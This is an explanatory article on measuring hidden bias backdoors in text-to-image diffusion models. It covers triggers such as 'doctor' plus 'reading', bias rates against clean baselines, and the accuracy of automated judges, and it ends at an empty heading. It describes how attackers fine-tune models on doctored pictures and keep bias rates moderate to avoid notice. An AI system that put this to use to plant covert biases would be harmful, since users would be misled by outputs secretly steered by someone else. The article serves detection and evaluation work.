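# Measuring hidden bias backdoors in text-to-image models: bias rates, clean baselines and output quality

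## What a hidden bias in an image generator is, and what must be measured

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E 3, turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Whoever trains the model, or supplies some of the pictures it learns from, can plant a hidden behaviour that security researchers call a backdoor. When a prompt contains certain words, the pictures tend to show something the user did not ask for, such as a skin tone, a brand of T-shirt or a sad expression. On other prompts, the model works much as it did before. To show that a model has a backdoor, an evaluator generates many pictures, counts those with the suspect feature, and compares the count with that of a model nobody has tampered with.

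### From a prompt to a picture

Researchers in this field usually test Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that anyone can download. Diffusion models make pictures by removing noise. In training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and adjust a neural network until it can predict the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise, then repeatedly uses the network to estimate the noise and removes some of it until a picture is left.

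Three parts do this work in Stable Diffusion, as Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, describe it. A text encoder converts the prompt into a set of numbers, its embedding. A denoising network works on a compressed version of the picture and takes the embedding as an input at every step. A decoder then expands the compressed result to full size. At each step the program computes one noise estimate with the prompt and one without, and combines them:

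$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the compressed noisy picture at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt's embedding, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt, and $s$ is a number of at least 1. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes, and $s$ amplifies it. The starting noise and the tendencies the network learned in training determine whatever the prompt does not specify.

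A number called the seed fixes the noise. Repeating a prompt with the same seed and settings gives the same picture, while changing the seed gives a different one. The prompt "A doctor reading a book" doesn't specify the doctor's age, sex or skin tone, or the colour of the wall, so these can vary from seed to seed. Over a thousand seeds, some kinds of doctor will appear far more often than others. A model's output for a prompt is therefore a distribution over pictures, and a claim that the model is biased is a claim about proportions in that distribution.

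Few people can afford to train a text-to-image model from scratch. The common alternative is fine-tuning, which means training a finished public model a little further on one's own pictures. An attacker can fine-tune a model on doctored examples and release it as an ordinary model, or leave doctored pictures online for other people to collect as training data.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) points out that a backdoor stays hidden only if the model still performs normally on inputs without the trigger.

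*Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) provides the central example. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion so that a prompt containing both "doctor" and "reading" would tend to produce a dark-skinned doctor. The pair of words is the trigger, and the dark skin is the target bias, a visual feature that the attacker wants but the prompt does not ask for. There is nothing wrong with a picture of a dark-skinned doctor, and Naseh and colleagues note that the same method could make pictures of the professions more representative. The fine-tuning is an attack because someone has secretly chosen the doctor's skin color when the user believes it was left open.

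With a two-word trigger, prompts fall into three classes. If the trigger words are "doctor" and "reading", "A doctor is reading a chart for the patients" is a triggered prompt because it contains both. "A doctor in a hospital corridor" and "a girl reading under a tree" are partial triggers because each contains only one. "A boat on a lake" is an ordinary prompt because it contains neither.

Naseh and colleagues built other trigger pairs in the same way: "president" and "writing" for a bald president in a red tie, "professor" and "cinematic" for a woman, and "Einstein" and "writing" for a top hat. Their study was titled *Injecting Bias in Text-To-Image Models via Composite-Trigger Backdoors* in June 2024, had a second title in the October 2024 preprint, and was published at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025 under a third, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models*. The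 abstract of the published version puts the cost of an attack at $10 to $15.

These triggers consist of ordinary words that users type anyway, so the attacker doesn't have to add them to the prompt. Earlier triggers hardly ever appear by chance. Struppek and colleagues mostly used odd characters, such as a Cyrillic "o" in place of the Latin one, and Zhai and colleagues used a zero-width space. The attacker has to secretly add such a trigger to the prompt, for instance through a tool that offers to improve people's prompts. The difference matters for measurement because users also type the ordinary words separately, and the backdoor is then supposed to stay inactive.

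Zhai and colleagues ran into this problem early, when they tried "I love diffusion" as a trigger and the planted image patch also appeared on prompts containing only some of those words. A change in the training fixed it, though their evidence is a set of sample images rather than a rate.

### Targets that are wrong on sight

The first backdoors in image generators produced obviously abnormal output. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, a prompt about boats on a lake with a single Cyrillic "o" yields pictures of the singer Rick Astley. A month later, in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) backdoored models that generate pictures from noise alone, without a prompt. In one of their demonstrations, adding a pair of eyeglasses to the starting noise makes a face-generating model always produce the same picture of a cat.

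Measurement is simple with a target like the cat. Chou and colleagues gave the attacker two goals, which later papers adopted. "High specificity" means that the trigger reliably produces the target, which they measured by the mean squared error between each output and the cat picture. "High utility" means that the model performs like a clean one while the backdoor is inactive, which they measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a distance between two sets of images. Neither measure requires knowing how often a clean face generator produces that cat.

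Struppek and colleagues examined the text encoder because they thought a success rate could not easily describe what their poisoned models did. They checked whether the embeddings of two triggered prompts were more similar to each other than those of two clean prompts. If the encoder maps every triggered prompt to "Rick Astley", the similarity is very high. This measure works when the backdoor's target replaces the prompt, but it is much less informative for their other kind of target, an added attribute or style, which leaves most of the prompt's meaning in place.

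Zhai and colleagues reported success rates for their attack, BadT2I, using classifiers they trained to recognise tampered pictures. The attack put a fixed patch in the upper left corner of the picture, swapped one object for another (a cat for a dog, a bicycle for a motorbike) or imposed a style. The highest success rates were 98.8% for a patch, 73% for an object and 75.7% for the style "black and white photo". Their results table gives an FID of 12.97 for the clean model but no attack success rate.

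The missing clean rate, shown as a dash, is not a problem for the patch or the cat, because a clean model will not put that patch in that corner and will rarely draw a cat when the prompt is about a dog. But a clean model does make some black-and-white photographs, and without knowing how many, a reader cannot tell how much of the 75.7% the backdoor contributed.

This pattern continues in *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers nine attacks on diffusion models. *BackdoorDM* sorts targets into five types: a fixed image, a patch, an added object, a replaced object and an added style. The list does not include a shift in a detail that the prompt left open.

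### Targets that look acceptable

*Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) argues that bias and advertising are more practical targets for an attacker than a preset image that ignores the prompt, and more likely to sway what users think. Naseh and colleagues place their biases in what they call the "unspecified features" of a picture. The picture still shows the doctor and the book that the prompt asked for, so the user has no reason to complain.

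A single biased picture is weak evidence of tampering. In the October 2024 preprint, 80.8% of the poisoned model's pictures on triggered prompts showed the target bias, compared with 18.2% of the clean model's. One picture of a dark-skinned doctor is therefore about 4.4 times as likely to come from the poisoned model as from the clean one (80.8 divided by 18.2). For the backdoor that replaces a face with a cat, the same ratio is so large that one picture is enough. An attacker can make a single biased picture even weaker evidence by aiming for a lower bias rate. Naseh and colleagues expect attackers to do so, since a rate close to 100% would attract attention.

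The 18.2% is also why the table must now include the clean model. Clean models have biases too, which come from their training data. Naseh and colleagues review a study by Naik and Nushi (2023), which found that a DALL-E model generated mostly young white men, while Stable Diffusion often generated white women. Naseh and colleagues therefore defined the bias rate as the share of generated images that show the target bias, which can be measured for any model, attacked or not. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) had already used backdoors to give models a known bias on which to test bias measures.

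The line between the two sorts of target is not sharp. A top hat on Einstein is an added object in the benchmark's terms, but the clean model also put one on him in 6.9% of its pictures for prompts with "Einstein" and "writing". A watercolour is an acceptable response to a prompt that names no medium. The right measurement depends on how often a clean model produces the feature unasked. If it practically never does, the success rate alone is enough. Otherwise, the success rate needs to be compared with the clean model's rate.

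Biases that look acceptable have since become their own line of research. *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, 2025) describes subtle and varied changes that preserve the meaning of the prompt, and *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, 2025) inserts logos into pictures without any trigger words.

### Three claims and a grid

The claim that a model contains a hidden bias backdoor has three parts. The bias rate on triggered prompts is high and well above the clean model's. The rate on partial triggers and ordinary prompts stays close to the clean model's. The model's images also match their prompts as closely, and look as good, as before.

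To check them, an evaluator needs a poisoned model, a clean model and all three classes of prompt. That makes a grid of six cells, each with a bias rate and a utility score. Naseh and colleagues report enough data to fill the grid for the doctor example. Their utility score is CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, with higher scores being better. The grid below has two partial-trigger rows because the trigger has two words.

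| Prompts | Poisoned model: bias rate | Clean model: bias rate | Poisoned model: CLIPScore | Clean model: CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.7% | 7.3% | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| Partial, "doctor" only | 33.9% | 16.6% | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| Partial, "reading" only | 31.1% | 9.8% | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Triggered, both words | 80.8% | 18.2% | 20.1 | 20.2 |

The bottom row supports the first claim by a wide margin. The second claim holds for ordinary prompts but fails for partial triggers. The poisoned model's rate is twice the clean model's with "doctor" alone, and three times with "reading" alone. Naseh and colleagues aimed to build a model whose output on partial triggers would be indistinguishable from normal. They list the rise on one-word prompts as a limitation, but call it not critical in most instances.

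The CLIPScore results appear to support the third claim, since the two models never differ by more than 0.1. But the difference stays that small even in the partial-trigger rows, where the bias has clearly spread. CLIPScore would fall if cats appeared in images for prompts about dogs, but a dark-skinned doctor matches the prompt "a doctor" as well as any other doctor does. A utility score therefore cannot detect this kind of spread, and an evaluator has to test the second claim separately from the third.

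Comparisons in the grid should be between the two models within a row, because changing the prompts affects even the clean model. Its bias rate rises from 7.3% on ordinary prompts to 18.2% on triggered ones, and its CLIPScore drops by about two points. This matters for defining a backdoored model. *AutoDebias* (Cai, 2026), which reuses the doctor example as one of 17 planted biases, counts a model as backdoored when the probability of the attribute exceeds a threshold set much higher than its natural rate. If the natural rate means the rate over prompts in general, it is about 7% for the doctor, and the clean model already reaches two and a half times that on prompts where the doctor is reading.

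Every percentage in the grid also depends on choices that Naseh and colleagues made before counting. They chose which model to treat as clean, which prompts to write, and how many seeds to run for each prompt. Because there were thousands of images, they used another AI model to judge who looks dark-skinned.

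## The bias rate on triggered prompts, set against a clean model

The 80.8% for the doctor backdoor is an average of 6,000 yes-or-no judgements, one for each picture. For a model $M$, a set of $n$ prompts and $K$ seeds per prompt, the bias rate is

$$\mathrm{BR}(M) = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J\big(M(x_i, s_{ik})\big)$$

Here $M(x_i, s_{ik})$ is the picture the model makes from prompt $x_i$ with the $k$-th seed for that prompt. $J$ is 1 if the judge classifies the picture as showing the target bias and 0 if not.

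Every prompt gets the same number of seeds, so the bias rate is the average of the rates for each prompt. Very different backdoors can have the same average. A rate of 50% could mean that half the pictures for every prompt show the feature, or that half the prompts always produce it and the rest never do. If some triggered prompts never produce it, the backdoor depends on something besides the trigger words, and an evaluator would want to know what that is.

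The formula needs a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you see a top hat?" Age is harder to judge because someone has to decide where "old" begins, and a stricter cut-off lowers the rate for both poisoned and clean models. The formula is a poor fit for Huang's attack, which uses a general direction for the bias in the space of prompt embeddings and adjusts it to each prompt, so there is no single feature to ask about. An evaluator could instead have judges score every picture on a scale, say from cheerful to sad, and compare the average scores of two models.

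### A rate that clean models have too

The bias rate formula does not include an attacker or a trigger. Naseh and colleagues say the rate measures unintended bias in a clean model, for instance from unrepresentative training data, and how well the attack worked in a poisoned model.

That description of the poisoned model's rate slightly overstates the attack's effect, because the rate includes whatever bias the model had before. The introduction to the June 2024 version reports a "bias success rate" of up to 80.77%, which is the doctor result. The clean model reached 18.20% on prompts with the same two words, so the attack doesn't account for all of the 80.77%.

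Researchers usually report an attack success rate without a clean-model baseline because they define the rate as the share of triggered generations that meet the attacker's goal, and a clean model has no attacker. The same calculation would work on a clean model, but nothing in the metric's name suggests doing it.

### Six backdoors

Naseh and colleagues tested five combinations of trigger and target in June 2024. The October 2024 preprint adds a sixth, in which the trigger words "president" and "writing" produce a yellow wall. Three of the six backdoors are in Stable Diffusion 2 and three in Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model from the same family. The clean model in each comparison is the original public version.

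For each combination, they used 300 triggered prompts: 100 short ones of up to 12 tokens (words or pieces of words), 100 of 15 to 25 tokens, and 100 of more than 30. They ran each prompt with 20 seeds, which makes 6,000 pictures per model and 12,000 per comparison. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, judged the results.

The table below gives the bias rates from the October 2024 preprint, with three comparisons calculated from them. If $p_1$ is the poisoned model's rate and $p_0$ the clean model's, then

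$$\text{excess bias} = p_1 - p_0, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}, \qquad \text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

The odds are the number of pictures with the feature divided by the number without it. For the doctor, the odds are 4.2 in the poisoned model and 0.22 in the clean one. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 18.9.

| Target bias | Trigger words | Model | Poisoned | Clean | Excess bias, in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
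|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned doctor | doctor, reading | SD 2 | 80.8% | 18.2% | 62.6 | 4.4 | 18.9 |
| Old Chinese person | Chinese, eating | SD XL | 68.8% | 43.9% | 24.9 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Female professor | professor, cinematic | SD XL | 68.5% | 8.6% | 59.9 | 8.0 | 23.1 |
| Bald president with red tie | president, writing | SD XL | 64.6% | 12.0% | 52.6 | 5.4 | 13.4 |
| Yellow wall | president, writing | SD 2 | 50.2% | 13.5% | 36.7 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
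| Einstein in a top hat | Einstein, writing | SD 2 | 47.4% | 6.9% | 40.5 | 6.9 | 12.2 |

All six bias rates rise, and five of them at least triple. The attacks rank differently depending on the measure. The doctor backdoor ranks first by bias rate and excess bias, second by odds ratio and fourth by ratio. The Einstein backdoor has the lowest bias rate but the second-highest ratio, because clean models so rarely show him in a top hat. The professor backdoor ranks first by both ratio and odds ratio.

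The old-person backdoor changes rank the most. It is second by the poisoned model's bias rate alone, just ahead of the female-professor backdoor, but last in all three comparisons with the clean model, which already draws an old person in 43.9% of its pictures for these prompts.

In the abstract of their October 2024 preprint, Naseh and colleagues claimed a 4–8× increase in bias. Four of the six ratios fall in that range. The other two are lower, at 3.7 for the yellow wall and 1.6 for the old person. The abstract they published in 2025 omits the claim. It also gives the number of generated images as over 200,000, compared with more than a million in the June 2024 abstract, so the rates in the published tables may differ from the preprint's.

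The table can't show which kinds of bias are easiest to plant. It reports each target for only one of the two models, so a difference between the professor and doctor bias rates could come from the target, the trigger words or the model.

### What a high clean rate does to the comparison

The old-person backdoor could not have reached a ratio of 4. Even if all 6,000 pictures had shown an old person, the ratio would have been 100 divided by 43.9, or 2.3. The ratio can't exceed $1/p_0$, so a fourfold increase requires a clean rate of 25% or less, and an eightfold increase requires 12.5% or less. Excess bias also has a maximum, $1 - p_0$, which is 56.1 points for the old person and 93.1 for Einstein's hat.

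This raises the question of whether the old-person backdoor is weak or merely short of room. One way to find out is to divide the excess bias by the headroom:

$$h = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

This number can be read as the share $h$ of pictures in which the backdoor activates, assuming that it always produces the target in those pictures and that the model behaves like the clean one in the rest. The poisoned model's rate is then $h + (1-h)\,p_0$, and solving for $h$ gives the formula above. Real backdoors are probably less all-or-nothing, but this is a useful approximation.

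By this measure, the doctor backdoor takes over in 77% of pictures, the professor backdoor in 66% and the bald-president backdoor in 60%. The other three, including the old-person backdoor, take over in 42% to 45%. So the old-person backdoor takes over about as often as the one that gives Einstein a hat. It changes fewer pictures because, in 44% of the cases where it takes over, the clean model would have drawn an old person anyway.

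Whether the backdoor counts as weak therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The model seems to have learned it about as thoroughly as two of the other models learned theirs. But its users would see fewer altered pictures than users of any other model in the table, which matters more for most purposes.

A stricter definition of "old" would probably change the ratio. The judge had to answer whether the person "looks old". If the question had been whether the person looks over 80, the clean rate would have been much lower. The same backdoor might then have shown a far higher ratio, or gone undetected if the people it produces look about 65. Ratios for features that come in degrees depend heavily on how the question defines the feature.

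### Difference, ratio or odds

Excess bias best summarizes how much the attack changes what people see. Out of 1,000 pictures generated from triggered prompts, the doctor backdoor adds about 626 dark-skinned doctors, and the old-person backdoor adds about 249 old people.

An evaluator could estimate the effect on a whole service by multiplying the excess by the number of triggered prompts. In a collection of roughly 7 million Midjourney prompts, Naseh and colleagues found "doctor" and "reading" together in three, and "Chinese" and "eating" together in eight. At one picture per prompt, the doctor backdoor would have added 1.9 biased pictures (3 × 0.626) and the old-person backdoor 2.0 (8 × 0.249). These counts are far too small to rank the attacks, but a more common trigger can make up for a smaller excess.

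The ratio is useful when an investigator has a single suspicious picture. It is 8.0 for a picture of a female professor and 1.6 for one of an old person eating, so the picture of the professor is much stronger evidence of a poisoned model.

A picture without the feature is evidence against the backdoor, with strength $(1-p_0)/(1-p_1)$. For the doctor this is 4.3, so one light-skinned doctor counts against the backdoor nearly as much as one dark-skinned doctor counts for it. For Einstein it is only 1.8, because he has no hat in more than half of the pictures from the poisoned model.

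Ratios also depend on which outcome the evaluator counts. Female professors become 8.0 times as common, while pictures without a female professor fall from 91.4% to 31.5%, a factor of 2.9. Both ratios describe the same change, so an author can choose the more impressive one. Ratios are also unstable when the clean rate is close to zero, and undefined when it is zero. On ordinary prompts, neither the clean nor the poisoned Stable Diffusion XL produced any bald presidents with red ties, so there is no ratio to report.

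The odds ratio doesn't depend on which outcome is counted. It equals the two strengths of evidence multiplied together, which for the professor is 8.0 × 2.9, or about 23. The clean rate doesn't cap it, so it is a reasonable choice for comparing attacks on features with very different clean rates. Logistic regression estimates odds ratios, so an evaluator could use it to test, for example, whether the backdoor works less well on long prompts than on short ones, while accounting for any change in the clean rate with length.

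The drawback of the odds ratio is that people misread it as a ratio of rates. The doctor backdoor has an odds ratio of 18.9, but dark-skinned doctors are only 4.4 times as common in the poisoned model's pictures as in the clean model's. The two ratios are nearly equal when both rates are very low, which is not the case for any of the six backdoors.

Authors should include both underlying rates in the table, whichever comparison they prefer. Readers can calculate every other comparison from the two rates, but they can't recover the rates from a single comparison. An excess of 40 points, for example, could be a rise from 5% to 45% or from 55% to 95%. Excess bias seems the safest headline number because it is hard to misread and doesn't become extreme when the clean rate is small.

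### Targets with two features

The bald president with a red tie is a compound target. Naseh and colleagues asked the judge two questions about each picture, one about baldness and one about the tie. Their name for the target suggests that a picture counts only if both answers are yes, but they don't state the rule.

The rule can make a large difference. In the invented example below, baldness and red ties occur independently of each other within each model.

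| | Bald | Red tie | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 15% | 40% | 6% | 49% |
| Poisoned model | 70% | 90% | 63% | 97% |

For the same models and pictures, the excess bias is 57 points and the ratio 10.5 if the evaluator requires both features, compared with 48 points and 2.0 if one feature is enough. Requiring both lowers the clean rate, and a low clean rate leads to high ratios. An attacker who wanted a high ratio could keep adding details to the target, such as a moustache or a blue carpet, until clean models almost never matched it.

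The rule also affects what the real result of 64.6% means. If it counts pictures with both features, then at least 64.6% of the presidents were bald and at least as many wore red ties. If it counts pictures with at least one, the whole rise from 12.0% could have come from red ties, with no increase in baldness.

Reporting four numbers for each model would remove the doubt: the share of pictures with both features, with baldness only, with the tie only, and with neither. These would also show whether the two features tend to appear together. An attacker's doctored pictures show baldness and the tie together, so a poisoned model may tend to produce both or neither. The share with both would then be higher than the product of the two separate rates, which the invented example uses. Clean models could also show some of this pattern if they tend to give both features to older men in suits, so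 the comparison with the clean model is needed here too.

### When a lower rate suits the attacker

Treating a larger excess over the clean model as a stronger attack fits poorly with the idea that attackers avoid bias rates close to 100%. Naseh and colleagues say the attacker's main goal is a consistently high success rate, but add that the attacker wants only a "reasonable number" of biased pictures. They assume that users mainly check whether a picture matches the prompt, and look at other details only when nearly every picture shares them.

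If a user asks for four pictures of a doctor reading, and the four are independent, the chance that all four doctors are dark-skinned is 0.1% with the clean model. It is 43% at the poisoned model's rate of 80.8%, and certain at a rate of 100%. An attacker who settled for a rate of 50% would lower the chance to 6%, but would also lose about half the excess bias. In practice, pictures from one prompt resemble each other, so runs of four would be more common than these figures suggest at every rate below 100%.

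The argument is plausible, but distance from 100% can't be the only factor. A top hat on Einstein is odd the first time it appears, so a rate of 47.4% may already be too high to escape notice. An old person at a restaurant table is unremarkable and appears in 43.9% of the clean model's pictures, so a rate of 68.8% would be hard to spot without counting. The high clean rate makes the attack harder to notice, though it also limits how much bias the attack can add.

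An average over 300 varied prompts can also understate how often one user sees the bias. When the same researchers ran a single prompt per backdoor with many seeds, the poisoned models produced the target in about 94% of pictures on average, and in all of them for some targets. A user who kept rerunning one of those prompts would see the bias nearly every time.

There is also little sign that anyone aimed for the moderate rates in the table. Naseh and colleagues used the same number of doctored pictures for every target, and the rates ranged from 47% to 81%. The automated system in the October 2024 preprint rejects a model whose bias score is too low, but has no upper limit. They still cite a rate that is "not excessively high" as a sign that the attack is hard to detect. By that reasoning, no result above the clean rate could count against the attack, since 95% would make it powerful and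 50% stealthy.

To test whether a backdoor can produce a chosen bias rate, the attacker would have to name the rate before the experiment, say 60%, and the evaluator would measure how far the model missed it. A backdoor that reached 95% would miss by 35 points, even though a ranking by bias rate would place it above one that hit 60% exactly. If nobody has named a rate, the evaluator can still report the excess bias over the clean model, but shouldn't assume that an attacker would prefer the attack with the larger excess.

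A lower rate also makes each picture weaker evidence, whether or not it shows the target. An investigator of the doctor backdoor would need, on average, about three and a half times as many independent pictures at a 50% rate as at 80.8% to gather equally strong evidence that the model is backdoored.

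## Who counts the biased images, and how often they are wrong

The six comparisons in the October 2024 preprint cover 72,000 images generated from triggered prompts. A single vision-language model, LLaVA v1.5, classified whether each image showed the target bias. Naseh and colleagues compared its labels with human labels for two features, dark skin and top hats, on 500 images each. LLaVA's errors are included in every bias rate and can shift the poisoned and clean models' rates by different amounts.

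### How a picture becomes a yes or a no

A vision-language model can classify an image given only a question about it. For the doctor backdoor, Naseh and colleagues counted the images for which the model answered yes to "Do you see a dark-skinned person?" The question doesn't mention the doctor, so an image of a light-skinned doctor with a dark-skinned patient would probably also be counted. One of their sample prompts, "A doctor is reading a chart for the patients", could produce such an image. The questions about age and gender refer to "the person", which is ambiguous when the image shows a professor in front of a class.

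In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3 and used BLIP, an older vision-language model, to judge two kinds of target. One was a whole replacement scene, and the other was a changed action, where a person who should be pointing at an animal holds, touches or kisses it instead. Their question to BLIP refers to "the animal" without naming it, so that BLIP's trouble telling animals apart doesn't affect the score.

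GPT-4o can also write the question. Lin and colleagues give it the prompt, the target and the type of target, and it produces a yes-or-no question and the answer. This saves work in a benchmark with many targets, but someone should read the questions, because their wording determines what counts as a success. Cai gives the vision-language model in AutoDebias fixed templates with strict formatting rules, which make the answers easier to count but don't ensure that they are correct.

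A trained classifier learns one distinction from examples. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers for objects and for styles such as pixel art. To get examples of a style, they used Stable Diffusion 3 to make two pictures from each caption, one with the style named in the prompt and one without. The pictures didn't need to be labelled by hand, but a picture counted as pixel art in training if the prompt asked for pixel art, even if the generator failed to produce that style.

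Chen and colleagues also scored the clean model and got 0% for all four kinds of target. This is good evidence that their judges rarely detect a target that isn't there, at least in clean pictures, but it doesn't show how often they miss one that is. The action backdoors reached only 76% to 77%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of changing an action through the text encoders. The result would look the same if BLIP had failed to recognise a quarter of the kisses, and they report no human check that could distinguish the two explanations.

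CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, can classify pictures without being given a question. The evaluator computes the similarity between a picture and a description of the target, and counts the picture if the similarity is above a threshold. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of models with hundreds of backdoors, sets the threshold at the 25th percentile of the similarities from clean generations. A quarter of those generations should therefore fail, but 94% to 96% of the clean model's pictures pass in the paper's results, so the threshold presumably came from a different set of clean pictures. Similarity thresholds suit targets that replace an object but work poorly for skin tone, because any picture of a doctor reading will be fairly similar to the text "a dark-skinned doctor reading".

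People are the most expensive judges, so researchers show them few pictures. Wang and colleagues had people judge 100 pictures per model. Their largest models contain 500 planted pairs of concepts, so if each picture tests one pair, at least 400 pairs went unchecked. A rate near 60% from 100 pictures also has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Only one annotator judged each picture, so nobody can tell how often a second would have disagreed.

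### The same attacks under different judges

Lin and colleagues used two judges to score five attacks that make a model draw a cat when the prompt asks for a dog. The judges were GPT-4o and a vision transformer (ViT), an image classifier that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Textual Inversion and DreamBooth teach a model a new concept from a few pictures, and attackers can misuse them. EvilEdit changes a model's weights directly. The last column gives the share of the prompt's other content that the images kept, also as judged by GPT-4o.

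| Attack | Success by ViT | Success by GPT-4o | Gap, in points | Other content preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | 95.4% | 96.8% | 1.4 | 5.5% |
| Textual Inversion | 76.3% | 88.7% | 12.4 | 30.3% |
| DreamBooth | 43.3% | 51.3% | 8.0 | 60.2% |
| EvilEdit | 37.1% | 61.1% | 24.0 | 85.3% |
| BadT2I | 24.8% | 40.3% | 15.5 | 82.2% |

EvilEdit usually fails when measured with ViT, but succeeds in three pictures out of five when measured with GPT-4o. The ranking also changes, with DreamBooth six points ahead of EvilEdit under ViT and ten points behind it under GPT-4o.

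Lin and colleagues say GPT-4o gives higher values because it takes in more of the picture, while the ViT matches one target to a predefined label. The last column fits that explanation. The gap is smallest for Rickrolling, which discards nearly everything else in the prompt and so probably leaves a cat as the main subject. It is largest for the two attacks that preserve the most other content. If a picture shows a cat on a sofa beside a table, "sofa" is a reasonable single label, but the right answer to "Is there a cat?" is still yes. The two judges may both be accurate but measure different things. For an attack that swaps one object within a scene, the yes-or-no question comes closer to measuring what the attacker wants.

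GPT-4o sometimes counts more attacks as successful than CLIP does, and sometimes fewer. In *PEPPER*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025) used both to measure how often attacks still worked after a defence, and say they verified both measures. For one Rickrolling trigger, the success rate was 55% by CLIP and 28% by GPT-4o. For one Textual Inversion trigger, under another defence, it was 34% by CLIP and 53% by GPT-4o, so no fixed adjustment could convert one measure's rates into the other's.

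In Wang and colleagues' results, attack success rates measured by CLIP and by people usually differ by only a few points. The largest gap is for the BAGM attack with 250 planted pairs, on prompts based on ImageNet, where the success rate is 59.4% by human judgment and 79.2% by CLIP. This gap deserves little weight because a copying error seems at least as likely as a real disagreement. The same 59.4% appears as the human score for BAGM on a different dataset, and the figures for EvilEdit are identical on all three datasets. The two measures differ far more on whether pictures from prompts without a trigger match the prompt. For BAGM with 500 planted pairs, on COCO captions, 77.2% of the pictures matched according to people and 34.2% according to CLIP.

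### Checking LLaVA against people

When two programs disagree, an evaluator needs human judgments of the same pictures to tell which one is wrong. Naseh and colleagues report three percentages for each of their two features: the rate according to people, the rate according to LLaVA, and the share of pictures on which they agreed. For skin tone these are 89.0%, 87.4% and 97.6%. For the top hat, both rates are 73.4%, but people and LLaVA agreed on only 90.4% of the pictures.

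If the human judgments are correct, these percentages are enough to work out LLaVA's errors. In the skin-tone set, people saw the feature in 445 of 500 pictures and LLaVA in 437, and they disagreed on 12. LLaVA's misses must therefore outnumber its false alarms by 8, which gives 10 misses and 2 false alarms. For the top hat, people and LLaVA reached the same total, so the 48 disagreements were 24 misses and 24 false alarms.

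| | Dark skin | Top hat |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present, according to people | 445 | 367 |
| Feature absent, according to people | 55 | 133 |
| Missed by LLaVA | 10 | 24 |
| False alarms by LLaVA | 2 | 24 |
| Sensitivity | 435/445 = 97.8% | 343/367 = 93.5% |
| Specificity | 53/55 = 96.4% | 109/133 = 82.0% |

Sensitivity is the share of pictures with the feature in which the judge detects it. Specificity is the share of pictures without the feature that the judge correctly rejects. The false-alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity, so it is 3.6% for dark skin and 18.0% for the top hat.

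The top-hat rates match at 73.4% because LLaVA's 24 errors in each direction cancel out. This happens only when hats are about as common as they are in this set. If 5% of the Einstein pictures showed a top hat and LLaVA had the same sensitivity and specificity, it would report hats in about 22% of the pictures, and more than three quarters of those reports would be false positives.

Overall agreement can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. A program that answered yes to every picture would have agreed with people on 89.0% of the skin-tone set. Naseh and colleagues cite 97.6% agreement on skin tone as support for using LLaVA, which is still a good result by comparison. But they also list automated classification as a limitation because the available models were "either too costly or not performing adequately". They report no human comparison for age, gender, baldness, red ties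 or yellow walls.

LLaVA v1.5 dates from 2023, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but an evaluator still has to measure how many they make. *OpenBias* (2024), a system that proposes possible biases and then looks for them, compares several question-answering models on pictures from Stable Diffusion XL before choosing a default judge.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Once the evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity, a little algebra can correct the bias rate. Suppose the true rate is $p$. The judge says yes to the pictures with the feature that it recognises, and to the pictures without it that trigger a false alarm:

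$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the doctor backdoor, the denominator is 0.978 + 0.964 − 1, or about 0.94. Correcting for LLaVA's errors raises the poisoned model's rate from 80.8% to about 82.0%, because LLaVA missed some dark-skinned doctors. It lowers the clean model's rate from 18.2% to about 15.5%, because most of that model's pictures lack the feature, so false alarms outnumber misses. The excess bias grows from 62.6 to 66.5 points, and the ratio from 4.4 to 5.3.

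The excess grows whenever an imperfect judge has the same error rates on both models, because the observed excess then equals the true excess multiplied by the denominator, which is less than 1. Such errors make a backdoor look weaker than it is, but can't make one appear where none exists.

The corrected clean rate is much less certain than the corrected poisoned rate. LLaVA's specificity for skin tone was measured on only 55 pictures, with 2 false alarms, so the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 1% to 12%. Across that range, with the sensitivity held fixed, the corrected poisoned rate stays between 80% and 83%, but the clean rate falls from 18% to 7%. The ratio of the two could be anywhere from 4.6 to nearly 12. Estimating the clean rate precisely requires many pictures that humans have judged to lack the feature, and a poisoned model produces few of them.

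### Where the correction breaks down

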